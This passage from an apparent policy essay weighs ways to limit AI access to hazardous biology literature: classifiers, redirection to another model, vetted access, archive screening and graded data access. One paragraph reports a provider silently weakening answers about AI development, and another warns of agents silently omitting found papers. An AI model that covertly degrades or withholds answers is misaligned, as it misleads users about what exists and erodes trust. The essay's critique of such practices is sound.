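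Safeguards will inevitably make some errors because good and bad uses can begin with the same work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers started by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Old warnings in toxicology, such as the forgotten reports on hexamethonium, can also save lives, but Fable 5 might well hand a safety researcher's request for similar reports to Opus 5.

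The checks cover the user's question and everything else the model reads, including search results and files. This matters for neglected findings because a hazardous paper can trigger the classifier even if the question looked harmless. Checking this material addresses the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in data filtering.

The more a model reads, the more likely it is to set off a false alarm. If each harmless page has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of triggering the classifier, an agent that reads 500 pages will trigger it at least once about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A broad search of old medical journals could easily involve that many pages. The researcher may also have to pay for the interruption, because Anthropic, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears.

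Users need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 openly redirected requests about biology and cybersecurity, but that Anthropic had chosen to weaken some answers about AI development without telling the user. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Anthropic's help page now lists requests about AI development among those that cause a visible switch.

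It would be especially harmful for an agent to leave out a paper silently during a literature search, because the user could mistake the omission for evidence that no such paper exists. The "soft certificates" that mathematicians post after unsuccessful AI searches would mean very little if models sometimes withheld what they had found. A provider can avoid this by telling the user that a restriction applied, without naming the paper.

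Redirecting requests to Opus 5 limits expert advice more than it limits access to papers. Finding and translating an old article takes less skill than correcting its method, and Opus 5 is also a capable model, with safeguards of its own.

### Access for vetted researchers

A company can loosen restrictions for people it has checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Applicants can also seek advanced capabilities in Anthropic's less restricted model, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to a set of vetted organisations. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers. Staff looked at whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

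In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, so that a security team can apply for the level that suits its work. A similar arrangement could let a medical historian search old toxicology literature without also getting help with molecular design.

The comparison with cybersecurity has a limit. A team that finds a software flaw can often fix it, and knowing about the flaw does much less harm once users have installed the fix. A biological weakness can't be fixed with an update, so a forgotten method may stay dangerous until someone develops a vaccine, a treatment or a detector. Biologists might therefore have to live with graded access for years.

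Checking a user's organisation works well for drug companies and university laboratories, but less well for outsiders such as Jesse Waites, the software engineer who searched the Dutch East India Company's records. An independent scholar, or a scientist at a little-known institute in a poor country, may not know anyone whom an American company would accept as a referee. University libraries could run restricted searches for such people if they had the staff.

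Vetting also cannot establish what someone intends to do. The users in all five biology cases that worried Anthropic were scientists. Having a reputable employer makes a person less likely to misuse findings and easier to identify afterwards if they do.

### Screening the archives

Another approach is to look for hazardous papers in the archives. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried this on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 2,361 that contained terms from official control lists. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. It scored each preprint three times, and the team flagged any that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

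The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, or 23 per cent, but all 1,000 already contained a listed term. If the older preprints on the shortlist are similar, the model would flag about 1 per cent of the whole collection. A flag does not mean that a preprint is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues say that many flagged studies have legitimate public-health aims, and that the scores do not measure whether anyone could use the information to cause harm.

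No experts checked the flags on any scale, so the screen has no known error rate. As partial substitutes, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 bioRxiv preprints without any listed term and 500 preprints from arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computing. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.001, against 1.16 for the shortlisted preprints. This shows that the model can distinguish virology from unrelated work, which is much easier than distinguishing dangerous virology from safe virology.

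They also measured how well the three runs agreed, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the runs and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion, and fewer than half of the values reached 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. At 0.33, the runs disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would by chance. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were right, since a model can make the same mistake in all three runs.

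The choice of model mattered even more. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 preprints an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. The share of preprints that a screen flags therefore depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The paper also uses inconsistent names for several of its criteria, which makes the results for individual criteria hard to interpret.

Screening forgotten papers for hazards would face the same obstacles as searching for them, such as scanned pages and unfamiliar languages. Hazardous papers would also be very rare. Suppose again that 22 of the 22.4 million papers in Ke and colleagues' Web of Science data are both hazardous and forgotten. A screen that caught all 22 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 224,000 false alarms. Experts who assessed 100 papers every working day would need about nine years to check them.

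A more accurate screen for dangerous papers is more useful to defenders, but its output is also more dangerous if leaked, because it is a short list of the papers an attacker would most like to read. A less accurate screen produces a longer list, which is less sensitive because nearly all the papers on it are harmless, but using that list would obstruct far more honest work.

Sharma and colleagues released their annotated data so that others could check it, while O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter had removed. Releasing the bioRxiv results probably adds little risk, since the preprints are recent and people who work on these subjects already know of many of them. Releasing similar results for forgotten papers would be a mistake, because their obscurity may be the main thing preventing their misuse. A team working on those papers could publish its method and totals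 and let a few vetted reviewers check a sample of the flags in private.

Sharma and colleagues suggest two uses for such a screen that do not require a public list. Biosafety committees could use it to decide which proposals experts should read first, and AI developers could use it to choose what to remove from training data. If each developer ran the screen on its own collection, no central list would have to circulate.

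### Graded access to data

Sharma and colleagues also propose that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to researchers who have proved who they are. They model this on dbGaP, an American database that controls access to genetic data. Authors could tick boxes at submission to declare sensitive content, so the journal would know where to apply the restriction.

The proposal could work for new papers, but it comes too late for those already in libraries. Even for new papers there is reason for doubt, because the screen flagged findings using only titles and abstracts, which the proposal would leave open.

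Graded access is more promising for collections that do not exist yet. A team that extracts results from thousands of old articles into a database or knowledge graph creates something more useful than the separate articles, and the team can decide who may search it. The judge in the *Progressive* case took a similar view of compilations in 1979. Other people can still compile the same articles, but they have to repeat the work.

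O'Brien and colleagues describe how a hosted model could use such a collection. The developer would filter hazardous biology out of the training data and keep it in a separate database. The model would have access to that information only when a trusted user asked for it. This design relies on the ability of filtered models to use information they are given after training. The developer could also add or delete an entry without retraining the model, and record who had viewed it.

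O'Brien and colleagues mention this only as a possibility, and it has the same drawback as other vetted access, since people outside recognised institutions might not qualify. It also does not help if the model can find the same paper on the open web, so the developer would need classifiers on the search results as well.

Libraries face a related choice when they digitise old journals. They could scan everything except hazardous reports, which would stay available in the reading room. But librarians would need expert help to recognise those reports, and holding back whole subjects to be safe would also keep useful work offline.

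### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Its developer cannot see the requests, vet the users or withdraw the copies. A downloaded copy includes only the changes the developer made before release, which is why O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on training data. Their result matters most for open-weight models, because safeguards added after the main training are much easier to undo than those based on training data.

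Some open-weight models have had few working safeguards from the start. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive hacking when British and American government institutes tested the model.

| Measure | Who has to act | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developers, before training | Limits what the model knows, but not what it can read | The same, and it lasts fairly well after release |
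| Classifiers and redirection | The company that runs the model | Can cover questions, answers and retrieved pages | Absent when people run the model themselves |
| Vetted access | The company, with institutions to confirm who applicants are | Can vary by user and subject | Impossible once the model is public |
| Archive screening | Archives, with experts to review the flags | Does not depend on the model | Does not depend on the model |
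| Graded data access | Journals, libraries and database owners | Works for data that nobody has copied | Works for data that nobody has copied |

The value of restrictions on a hosted model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months, and on one test of coding agents Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7 per cent against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap matters even less for finding papers, because GPT-5 could already recover and translate Pommerenke's work in 2025, and the best open-weight models have had more than a year of development since then. Restrictions on hosted models therefore mainly delay access to the most expert help, which can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

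One company's restraint also achieves little if its competitors do not share it. On Moonshot's hacking test, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, more than the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released, so someone who wanted the stronger hacking model could choose DeepSeek's. Data filtering costs a developer little, so governments or large customers could reasonably ask every developer to do it. It would be harder to demand classifiers because they annoy paying users.

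Archives can affect both kinds of model, since an open-weight model also has to get its documents from somewhere. A publisher could leave ordinary reading open but require a login to download full text in bulk. That would be more targeted than blocking an automated tool entirely, as the American Meteorological Society's website did with Claude Code. The login requirement would have to cover the major copies of a collection, or users would go to whichever archive had the weakest checks.

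Governments and suppliers can control dangerous materials without relying on AI companies or archives. They can apply these controls whether a person learned of a method from a famous paper, a forgotten one or a language model. In the botulinum case, the law continued to limit who could have the bacterium after federal scientists had released its sequence. Such controls add no work for historians or mathematicians, though laboratories that need the materials have to complete paperwork.
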